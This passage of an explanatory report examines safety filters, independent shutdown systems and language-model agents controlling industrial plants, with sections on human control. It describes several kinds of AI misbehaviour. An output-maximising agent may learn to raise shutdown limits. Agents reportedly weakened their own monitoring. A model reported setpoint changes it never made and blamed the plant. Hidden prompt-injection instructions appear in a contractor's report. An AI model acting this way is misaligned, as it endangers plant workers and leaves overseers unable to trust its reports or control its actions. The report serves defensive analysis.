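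According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), filters can cause chattering, in which commands flip rapidly back and forth. A Simplex system must confine the agent to situations from which engineers can show the backup controller can recover. The paper's remedy is to keep several backup controllers and choose among them according to the circumstances. This kept a path-following robot safe despite deliberately introduced faults.

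In chemical plants, the backup controller can be the conventional one that ran the process before. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a scheme that accepts a learned controller's action only if it meets set conditions for stability and safety. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over.

### The independent safety system

A safety instrumented system should not share a computer, a network or a sensor with the agent, as the inner layers often do. For the tank, it could consist of a second level sensor, a small dedicated computer and a separate shut-off valve that stops the inflow at 4.9 metres, regardless of what the agent or the filter commands.

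IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Under IEC 61511, an owner can generally assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection within the ordinary control system. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls such protection "low integrity". An owner who needs to make an accident a hundred times less likely therefore can't rely on limits in the ordinary controller alone.

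The standards rank the strength of protection by safety integrity level, or SIL. A demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act, and HSE treats demands as infrequent if they come no more than once a year.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed, for infrequent demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
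| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The main worry with equipment that rarely acts is a hidden fault. A shut-off valve may stick open without anyone knowing until the next test or emergency. HSE explains that the probability that the system will fail when needed keeps rising until someone finds and repairs the fault.

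Suppose a system with a single channel (one sensor, one computer and one valve) develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour, and staff test it every T hours. Immediately after a test, the probability of a hidden fault is close to zero. Just before the next test, it is about λT. The average probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is therefore:

PFD ≈ λT/2

If λ is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and staff test the system once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the PFD is 2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.009. That is just inside the range for SIL 2, though the standards also set requirements for design and management. If an agent causes one dangerous demand every ten years, the expected rate of unprotected events is 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009 a year, or about one every 1,100 years.

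An independent safety system is a strong argument for giving an agent more freedom, because the agent then needn't be extremely reliable. As calculated earlier, four years of continuous running without a failure can rule out only failures more frequent than one every 16 months. But even if the agent failed that often, and the safety system had to respond each time, there would be only about one unprotected event every 150 years. Establishing the same figure from the agent's record alone would take about 450 years without a failure.

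The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. IEC 61508 has fuller formulas that can allow for imperfect tests and equipment downtime, and the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2012) includes them. If the yearly test missed one fault in ten, and those faults stayed hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the PFD would nearly double to 0.017, and the system would drop to SIL 1.

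### What breaks the sum

Accidents are much more frequent if an agent often pushes the plant to its limits. If it causes a demand every month, a demand will probably occur before the next yearly test can reveal a hidden fault, so nearly every fault leads to an accident. The accident rate rises to about 0.016 a year, or one accident every 60 years. This rate is close to the fault rate and 18 times the earlier figure. The same equipment that reached SIL 2 for infrequent demands now reaches only SIL 1.

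Sharing sensors similarly weakens protection. Suppose the agent and the safety system read the same level sensor, and one in ten of the agent's dangerous demands happens because that sensor reads too low. The safety system will miss all of these. With one dangerous demand every ten years, these misses alone add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 unprotected events a year, over ten times the original total.

A second sensor of the same type may not help much, because duplicated systems can share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns. A radar gauge and a mechanical float are less likely to fail for the same reason. HSE also counts shared utilities as part of the safety system if the system needs them to work. If a shut-off valve needs compressed air to close, an agent that turns off the compressor to save energy has disabled the valve.

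The most serious problem is an agent that can bypass or reconfigure the safety system. CISA lists "safety-process bypasses" among the risks of bringing AI into plants. Maintenance staff sometimes have good reason to bypass a shutdown for a few hours while they test a sensor. A bypass that was on 1 percent of the time would roughly double the shutdown's average probability of failure on demand (PFD), from 0.009 to 0.019.

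Even that figure holds only if bypasses and emergencies coincide purely by chance. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise output gets less reward whenever the plant shuts down. If it can raise the shutdown level, training may well teach it to do so just when the tank is filling. The safety system should therefore send its readings to the agent but accept no commands from it, and changing the safety system's settings should require a physical key. These measures also protect the plant if an intruder takes over the agent.

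### Can the safety system itself use AI?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. Engineers can put conventional protection around equipment that AI controls, use AI as a tool for designing safety functions, or put AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that recognises a person behind a truck and applies the brakes.

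AI inside a safety function is the hardest of these to justify, but ruling it out would be a mistake, because conventional sensors may be worse at telling a person from a rock. TR 5469 warns that a model may learn too much from common cases and overlook rare but critical ones. If the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour also moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the evidence that it was safe.

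One proposal is to leave the AI component as it is and add a monitor that engineers can verify. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes this approach for cars. The monitor detects when the AI has failed without warning and puts the car into a safe state, and engineers base their safety case on the monitor. This is promising where failures leave some trace, such as inputs unlike the training data. But if the camera system misses a pedestrian in ordinary conditions, the monitor needs another way to detect the pedestrian.

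TR 5469 describes methods and problems but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing TS 22440. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it on 11 April 2026.

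### Hazards that get past the boundary

A filter enforces only the limits engineers give it. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kushwaha and Biron trained agents to balance carts and fly small drones in simulation. With one of their two learning methods, no agent broke a limit encoded in its filter on any of the six tasks. But on the two hardest drone tasks, the drones broke other limits, such as speed and tilt limits, in 6 and 13 percent of steps. Similarly, the tank's filter would prevent an overflow but would let the agent mix two chemicals that react violently, unless someone had also forbidden that.

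A filter also can't do more than the equipment allows. When the drones were 5 percent heavier, every flight in those two tasks fell below the minimum altitude, even though the filter was meant to enforce it. Giving the filter a far more accurate model of the drone didn't help, because the extra weight had used up half of the motors' spare thrust. Likewise, if a burst pipe pours 3 cubic metres a minute into the tank and only 2 can flow out, the tank will overflow even if the filter closes the inlet valve completely.

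Bad sensor data shifts the limit that the filter enforces without anyone noticing. If the level sensor reads 30 centimetres too low, it will report 4.2 metres when the level is really 4.5, and the filter will permit an inflow of 2.8 cubic metres a minute instead of 2.5. The filter will then let the tank approach 5.3 metres, because the sensor will report that level as 5. A separate safety system with its own sensor should stop the inflow before that happens.

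Some machines, like the Viking Sky, cannot stop safely, and some chemical reactions become more dangerous if the stirring or cooling stops. For these, the last layer has to keep something running, such as a simple controller that holds a ship away from the rocks. A filter for ships also has to consider more than distance, or it might turn a ship left when the other vessel's operator expected it to turn right. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), which applies barrier functions to uncrewed boats, concludes that a filter works better with behaviour based on the COLREG collision rules.

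Limits can also reduce performance. For two simulated walking and running robots, Kushwaha and Biron found that a safety margin large enough to pass their tests removed most of the reward the robots could earn. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid overly cautious behaviour by applying a filter during training. Their humanoid robot learned the limits well enough to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without the filter. But without the filter, the boundary exists only in the agent's learned behaviour, and further training could erase it. A plant would do better to train the agent with the filter, so that the filter rarely has to intervene, and then leave it on during operation.

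### Taking authority back

An agent may become less fit to hold its authority over time. CISA warns of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the plant no longer resembles its training data, for example after deposits build up in a pipe or the owner changes the raw material. To catch drift, CISA advises owners to define safe operating bounds and watch for unusual behaviour.

Owners can detect drift by comparing the agent's predictions with what happens. Suppose the agent predicts the tank level every minute, with errors that normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If an error above 3 centimetres returned control to the conventional controller, an agent working normally would lose its authority about every six hours. Requiring two such errors in a row would reduce this to about once every 95 days, but would delay the handover by a minute. The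 real interval would be shorter, because errors in neighbouring minutes tend to be similar. Owners can also count how often the filter cuts a command or the safety system has to act, since a rising count suggests that something has changed.

Reverting safely to a conventional controller takes preparation. The controller has to follow the actual valve position while it waits, or the valve may jump when the controller takes over. CISA also wants owners' incident plans to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. Withdrawal of the agent's authority can be automatic, but a person should decide when to restore it. Nesti and colleagues designed their rover so that, after a safety stop, the neural network couldn't drive again until a person had acknowledged the stop.

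Researchers have also tried to automate the decision to grant authority. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) built a test that approves a learned controller, rejects it or abstains. If the test abstains, a conventional controller runs the process. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, wrong approvals came to 4.4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative, and the test approved or rejected 88.6 percent of controllers.

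These results depended on the simulated conditions matching those the test was set up for. When conditions shifted by 30 percent, wrong approvals rose to 19.4 percent. Regular recalibration brought this down to 9.2 percent, still twice the original figure. The standard was also lenient, since a controller counted as safe if it failed in no more than 5 percent of scenarios. A test like this could help an owner decide which controllers to try, but it couldn't replace the safety system behind them.

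Software updates require a new approval. Kushwaha and Biron state that their certificate covers one fixed controller and lapses after any update. To renew it, an engineer runs 300 new simulated episodes and accepts at most eight unsafe ones, which supports the claim that fewer than 5 percent of episodes are unsafe. Of the 80 controllers they trained with filters, 68 passed. The test needs few enough episodes to repeat after every update, but 5 percent is far too high for a hazardous plant. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes with no unsafe ones, and the result would still depend on how closely the simulator matched the plant.

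Updating the agent can also weaken a filter that hasn't changed. Kushwaha and Biron set one filter's safety margin to cover 95 percent of its model's errors under the controller that supplied the data. Under newly trained controllers, which acted in ways the data didn't include, the margin covered as few as 3 percent. Engineers should retest the filter whenever they update the agent. The independent safety system is less sensitive to updates, since its probability of failure on demand (PFD) doesn't depend on the agent's version. But a new version may more often create dangerous situations that require the safety system to act, so an owner could tighten the agent's limits at first and count these demands before restoring the old limits.

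## Should agents built on language models control equipment?

The agent at Yokkaichi only takes measurements from a distillation column and sets two valves. Suppliers and researchers are now trying a more general agent built on a language model, which is software that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Engineers connect the model to tools, such as programs that look up a temperature or write a setpoint. An operator can then type a goal in ordinary words, and the model chooses which tools to use. This flexibility could be valuable in an emergency that nobody planned for, but it makes the agent's behaviour much harder to predict.

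### Why these agents are harder to test

Suppose a conventional controller uses five measurements. If engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations, and they can test them all in a simulator. A language model takes in text as well as numbers. Even a 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Two messages that mean the same to an operator may also lead the model to different actions.

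An agent can also act differently on the same message because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build randomness into language models. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous choice one in every 20 times it receives a particular alarm. It will pass a single test 95 percent of the time, and ten tests in a row about 60 percent of the time. Engineers can often turn the randomness off, but the agent may still act differently if the wording of the alarm changes slightly.

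At Yokkaichi, engineers wrote the agent's aims into a reward formula and checked the results before the agent controlled any valves. A language-model agent gets its aims from instructions that someone may have typed that day. It may also work from manuals, logs and messages that people outside the plant wrote.

### What plants use in late 2026

Many of the new products only advise. Emerson (2026), which makes control systems for power and water plants, announced five agents in July for launch in the autumn. One ranks alarms when hundreds arrive together, and another works out why a turbine's start-up sequence has stalled. The agents act only with human approval. Siemens' *How Agentic AI Can Transform Industrial Operations* also describes leaving final review and approval to human experts.

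Other products draft material that people later use to run a plant. In Honeywell's Experion Cognition, a small language model turns a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). Colin Hams, a manager at Honeywell, said the software does not write these instructions during an incident, because AI can be flawed and hallucinate. Process experts verify each one beforehand. This is a sensible use of a language model, because the result is a fixed procedure that engineers can test like any other.

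Language models can draft control code. *PLCBench* (2026) cites Agents4PLC, a research system that writes and checks code for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The IEEE Computer Society describes a next phase in which agents refine control logic in a simulated copy of a plant before anyone lets them act on the real one.

Honeywell has gone further at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge announced the completion of a proof of concept there in January 2026, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (Honeywell, 2026). An agent identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight", according to *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), an article that Honeywell supplied. Neither source gives the number of situations or mistakes, or how often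 operators stepped in.

It is also unclear whether a language model chose any of the actions at Ruwais. According to Control Global, the product's agents that handle live situations use machine learning and fixed rules, and the language model helps prepare their instructions. The product can act by itself, for example by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Any controller that relies on the sensor then acts on that value.

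### Fourteen runs on a real plant

Researchers in South Korea have let language models change setpoints on real equipment (Joo and Kim, 2026, *Narrow and Deep*). Their test plant supplies very dry air to a chamber, as industrial dry rooms require. The agents had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the air's dew point, a measure of its moisture, into a narrow band. Fixed code checked every command. It let the agents change only one setpoint per run, kept that setpoint within a set range, and limited how much and how often it could change.

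The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. Both failures were temperature runs that began with an unusually warm chamber, so the target may have been out of reach.

The fixed code rejected 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the agents were not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The agents did not know the limits in advance, so some rejections were inevitable. But 11 of the 15 forbidden commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting along with the supply-air temperature. An agent that knows more about a plant may therefore try, with good reason, to change more of its settings.

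The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes that never happened. In one temperature run, the model GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. The readings twice showed the old setpoint, and its responses attributed the discrepancy to the plant.

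A supervisor who relied on those reports would have believed for three hours that the agent was correcting the temperature. Asking the supervisor to approve each action wouldn't have helped, because there were no actions to approve. A display based on the fixed code's command log would have shown that nothing was happening. Operators need such a display even, and perhaps especially, when the agent writes excellent summaries.

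Joo and Kim also counted factual claims that had no support in the data the agent had just received. These made up 24 to 68 percent of the claims in a run with GLM-5.2, and 4 to 19 percent with gpt-5.6-sol, a stronger model that checked the plant before every response. That is a large improvement, but the stronger model ran only the dew-point task.

### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language-model agents on emergencies in a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. They created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. When nobody intervened, 18 of the 20 ended with the plant stopping.

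The agents could change setpoints, cut production, start a spare pump or request a few emergency measures, but they could not bypass the safety system. In one arrangement, any valid command took effect, while the other four checked it first. In the first of these, the same model judged its own proposal. The second simulated the next 30 minutes. The third applied fixed rules, which required the agent to cite real measurements, name the hazard and follow the operating procedure. The fourth combined the rules with a simulation. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

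| Model | No check | Same model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, able to act every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, acting on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, acting on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

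The checks helped most when the model was weak or had many chances to act. In those two cases, having the model judge its own proposals led to two more stops than having no check. Each combination ran only once, so a difference that small could be chance. It could also plausibly arise because a model that is wrong about a leak when it proposes an action will probably be wrong again when it judges that action.

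Without a simulation check, one agent responded to a leak from a drum by lowering the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes if nobody had intervened. With the check, the agent instead cut production and reduced the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running.

The fixed rules also had gaps. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted deliberately improper proposals, and the rules blocked them in 12 of 20 cases. Such rules check whether an action has the required documentation, but a well-documented action can still be a bad one. The simulation check has a different weakness, because it used an exact copy of the simulated plant, and no owner of a real plant has an exact copy of theirs.

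The simulated plant also paused while the agents worked, which gave them time they would not have in a real plant. With the simulation check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds per decision. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant would stop after about 414 seconds. Even if the agent had noticed the fault instantly, an average decision would have left about nine seconds for the spare pump to take effect. GPT-5 nano was fast enough, taking 8 seconds without a check and 28 with the fixed rules.

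Other designs limit how long the agent may try. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a framework from 2025, allows a fixed number of attempts and then hands control to a cautious fallback or a person. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the safety system takes over if the agent finds no safe plan in time. Such limits are necessary, but a person who takes over at that point has lost the minutes the agent spent trying.

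### Instructions from the wrong place

A language model may follow instructions that its owner never gave. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the model will process. For example, a contractor's inspection report might contain a line in white text on a white page, saying that the level sensor reads too high and the tank can safely take another 30 centimetres. A person would not see the line, but an agent summarising the report might act on it.

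David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text. This makes the model vulnerable to prompt injection, which he thinks engineers may never completely prevent. Filtering out suspicious phrases doesn't work well, since an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

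An attacker has a second route through industrial documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) points out that many industrial tools scan existing documents to produce new ones, which influence later technical work. The contractor's hidden line could end up in an official operating procedure, and a person might follow it months later with no agent involved.

David C recommends limiting what the system can do with safeguards that don't use a language model. He also passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A contractor has no authority to change the tank's maximum level, so an agent processing the contractor's report shouldn't have it either. The rule is harder to apply when one agent summarises the report and another controls the tank, because the hidden instruction may survive in the summary.

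An agent can also read instructions from the right person too broadly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents built on its models had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A plant operator who types "keep the unit running until morning" probably doesn't mean that the agent may silence alarms or raise a shutdown limit. The agent's authority should therefore come from a fixed list of permitted commands, so that a carelessly worded instruction can't extend it.

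### What an attacker would gain

An attacker who takes over an agent can do anything the agent is permitted to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in four other countries, gives the example of an agent that handles a company's purchasing. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action. CISA's advice to log AI under its own identity would help investigators tell the agent's actions from an employee's, but not from those of an attacker using the agent.

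An agent's ordinary mistakes are more or less random, and most happen at harmless moments. An attacker can choose the worst permitted command and wait for the worst time to send it, such as an afternoon when maintenance staff have bypassed a shutdown. Before granting authority, an owner should therefore work out how much harm the worst sequence of permitted commands could do, however unlikely the model is to produce it by accident.

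With the reactor's setpoint restricted to between 76 and 84 degrees, an attacker who controlled the agent could at worst push the temperature up and down within that range, spoiling some product and wearing out a valve. If the agent could also change the two limits, they would no longer restrict the damage.

An attacker can also strike many plants at once. Suppose the same supplier's agent runs 100 plants, and each has a shut-off system that fails on 0.9 percent of demands, like the one calculated earlier for the tank. If an attacker used the supplier's update service to push all 100 plants to their limits on the same day, the chance that at least one shut-off would fail is:

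1 − (1 − 0.009)^100 ≈ 0.60

For one plant with one dangerous demand every ten years, the same equipment gave an expected 1,100 years between unprotected events.

In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton against a plant's safety system. The original report on the malware, which *PLCBench* cites, described "operational disruption to critical infrastructure". A safety system that accepted commands from an agent would give such intruders another way to attack it.

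In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens industrial controllers, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*. Attackers were searching the internet for exposed controllers and preparing AI-generated attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The same week, Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran of carrying out a series of attacks on American water systems. An agent with write access to a plant's controllers would give such attackers another way to reach them.

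### The case for wider authority

Supporters can reasonably point out that conventional automation often cannot handle unusual events. Hams says that control systems handle steady running well but that plants still rely on people when conditions change. He adds that an operator who oversees hundreds of variables in normal running can actively follow only three to five in an abnormal event. The acetone simulation suggests that an agent could help. With some form of check, the three more capable models cut stops from 18 to between five and eight.

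That comparison favours the agents, however, because the alternative was doing nothing. A real plant has operators, and Vyas and Mercangöz did not test any. In seven of the 20 scenarios, most of the agents failed. Of the other 13, eight involved a failed pump with a spare beside it. A conventional rule can start a spare pump, so much of the benefit may have been achievable with much simpler automation.

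Language models have a clearer advantage in using what a company has written down. Hams cites a projection that about 40 percent of the industrial workforce will retire within a decade, and Honeywell presents its agents as a way for newer operators to run a plant as a veteran would. Joo and Kim found some support for this. When they added a description of the plant to the prompt, models avoided the most tempting mistake in about 80 percent of trials, up from about 61 percent. The smallest model with the description scored higher than the largest one without it.

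The models could search the plant's operating journal in 80 diagnosis trials but did so only four times. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent knows what is in the manual just because it has the file. Giving such an agent to a beginner is also a problem, because a beginner is the least likely to notice when it invents a reading.

Models are improving quickly, which is the strongest reason to expect wider use. Vyas and Mercangöz used small models, far weaker than the best available in late 2026, and better models will probably choose better actions. Ford predicts that AI may soon be capable of more responsibility than companies are willing to give it. But each new model makes the old one's record less relevant, and choosing better actions doesn't by itself stop an agent from obeying a hidden instruction. It would be a mistake to set an agent's limits today according to how reliable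 next year's model is expected to be.

Ford wants companies to expand an agent's authority in steps, with explicit rules about what it may recommend and what it may carry out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use such agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Both positions depend on limits that the agent can't change, and they differ mainly over whether good limits can make controlling a chemical process a low-risk task. For some processes, limits probably can do this, if the most harmful command they permit would only waste steam.

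### Tasks the evidence supports

The evidence supports using language models to read and explain. An agent can rank alarms, find the right procedure and suggest causes for a fault without being able to move a valve. CISA encourages plants to push data out to AI systems without giving them lasting access to the control network. An agent set up this way may still mislead an operator, so its suggestions should appear beside the instrument readings they rely on.

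Agents can also reasonably draft procedures and control code, provided that experts check and test the drafts before use. The checking has to be thorough, because a mistake in a procedure may go unnoticed until someone needs the procedure. But engineers have days to find the mistake and can run the draft through a simulator as often as they like.

The Korean runs support little more than letting an agent adjust a setpoint on equipment that tolerates mistakes, with fixed code enforcing the limits. Even if none of the 14 runs was harmful, the true rate of harmful runs could be as high as about one in five. A company that wants to try this should choose a process where every permitted setpoint is safe, and should take its records from the fixed code rather than from the agent.

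So far, the evidence on discrete emergency actions, such as starting a spare pump or cutting production, comes from simulation. An agent could usefully propose these actions to an operator, who would have had about seven minutes to respond in the fastest single-pump failure. The evidence does not support letting a language model change shutdown limits, bypass protection or decide whether a plant is safe, which are also the powers an attacker would value most.

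By the same reasoning, language models could have some modest uses on ships and in mines. A language model could draft a voyage plan, which the master would have to approve anyway under the MASS Code. It would be a poor choice for avoiding collisions, because engineers can build software for that one task and test it on thousands of encounters. In a mine, a language model could suggest which truck should go to which excavator. If it made a bad suggestion, traffic software like Hitachi's would still stop two driverless trucks from entering the same section of road at once.

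## What makes human control meaningful, and who answers for the machine?

Even when an owner sets firm limits on an agent, it can be unclear who answers for harm the agent does within them. Philosophers and engineers often approach this problem through the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and still has no agreed definition. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on such weapons.

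Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase "meaningful human control" into two conditions that designers could try to meet. They began with a theory of responsibility for everyday actions, which holds that a person is responsible if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of going outdoors may see a good reason to help a stranger in the street but be unable to act on it. Someone acting under brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same two conditions to it.

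### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system's behavior to change when the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A ship's software could fail in the same way. If it has learned to avoid large radar echoes, it will seem to avoid boats, but it will not avoid a small wooden boat that returns only a weak echo.

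The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The relevant decision may have come much earlier. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

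Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons think an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. For example, an emergency valve that closes at high pressure does so for the reason its engineers had in mind, and they understood both the valve and their responsibility for it.

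Owners can also improve tracking without changing the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that can't safely deal with cyclists. Mines do something similar when they reserve roads for driverless trucks.

Human approval can fail both conditions. Suppose a remote operator is asked to approve a straight course into harbour. The software has mistaken a fishing boat for a patch of waves, so the screen shows clear water, and the operator approves. They would have approved whether or not the boat was there, so their decision did not depend on the fact that mattered most. Tracing fails too if the operator believes that the software detects every boat, or regards the button as a formality. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* likewise argues that a final approval button creates only the appearance of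 control if the operator lacks the information, understanding or opportunity to act.

The two conditions do not settle whose reasons count. A shipowner has a reason to save fuel, and a fishing crew has a reason to want more room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful control may still serve bad ends. In their example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control and is therefore plainly to blame. By the same reasoning, an owner who knowingly programs a ship to pass dangerously close to fishing boats has meaningful control over it. Meaningful control helps to show who should answer for an action, but people still have to judge whether the action was right.

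### A ship and a distillation column

The imagined coastal cargo ship from earlier is allowed to turn by up to 20 degrees in open water without approval. One rough night, it passes too close to a small wooden boat and swamps it.

The designer knew from trials that the software sometimes missed such boats, but assumed someone ashore would notice them. The remote operator knew they were supposed to step in, but had never seen the trial results and thought the software missed almost nothing. The master, also ashore, accepted responsibility for the ship and relied on the operator. The company had approved the arrangement based on a short summary.

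Each of them may have acted in good faith, but nobody both understood the weakness and thought they were responsible for dealing with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version in which the programmers know the machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine. No one person meets the tracing condition, so the system is outside meaningful human control even though nobody misused it.

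The company might fix this cheaply by giving the master the trial results and the power to keep the ship out of fishing grounds on rough nights. The ship would then respond better to the danger with the same software. If the master sent it there anyway, its conduct would be traceable to someone who knew the risk.

An agent like the one at Yokkaichi does better on both conditions. It responds to the aims that engineers put into its reward formula, but not to any reasons they left out. If a maintenance crew were working beside the column and the plant manager wanted the column run more gently than usual, the agent would not take this into account. The operators would know, though, and could switch the agent off. So the agent fails the tracking condition on its own but meets it together with its operators, which is why it makes sense to apply the condition to the people and equipment as a whole.

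Tracing also looks sound, since engineers and veteran operators vetted the agent before it controlled the valves. But tracing can weaken even if the software stays the same. If those engineers leave, and their successors know only that the agent has always worked, nobody who understands its limits may be left. An owner should therefore review an agent's authority when key staff leave as well as when the software changes.

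A reasonable division of responsibility for the two machines might look like this:

| Party | On the ship | At the column | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Maker of the navigation software | Engineers who wrote the reward and trained the agent | Weaknesses they knew about, or should have found, and did not report |
| Operator | Remote operator | Control-room operator | Problems they could see and had time to stop |
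| Person in command | Master | Plant manager | Running the machine in conditions they knew to be unsafe |
| Company | Shipowner | Plant owner | The authority it granted, and the staff, training and information it provided |

### Four properties to build in

Tracking and tracing give an engineer goals but little guidance on how to meet them. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that are more practical, and illustrate them with driverless cars and hiring software.

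The system should have an explicit domain of use that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. A ship's operational envelope may include handling 20 vessels within six nautical miles, but the owner might still decide to keep the ship away from a crowded regatta, because the people in small boats never agreed to share the water with it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that moral limits are blurred and hard to put into software, so they want people to decide when to depart from them. They also want designers to consider whether to use AI in a given setting at all.

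People and machines should also have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of a driver who thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. The officers on the Manawanui made the opposite mistake, thinking they were steering when the autopilot was. A machine also needs a picture of its supervisor. If a ship's software assumes an operator will answer within ten seconds, somebody should have tested that assumption on real operators.

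The third property concerns the balance between what people answer for and what they can do:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be held responsible for something they have no authority over, or given authority over something they cannot control. Being able to control something takes skill, information, tools and time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations, and so is not involved enough to use that authority well. Similarly, an operator with a stop button and half a second to press it has authority but too little time to use it well, and a second button would not help.

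Finally, the machine's actions should be linked to human decisions. People who make a decision with moral consequences should know that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out, and an investigator should be able to trace any outcome to the human decisions behind it. Suppose a manager cuts a ship's minimum distance for passing other vessels from a mile to half a mile. The record should show who made the change, why, and what they knew about the danger. If the ship later hits a yacht at night, the investigator can then examine the manager's decision as well as the actions of the operator on duty.

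The backward link is much easier to check than the forward one. A company can prove that a manager signed a form, but the signature doesn't prove that the manager thought about the yacht.

### When nobody seems responsible

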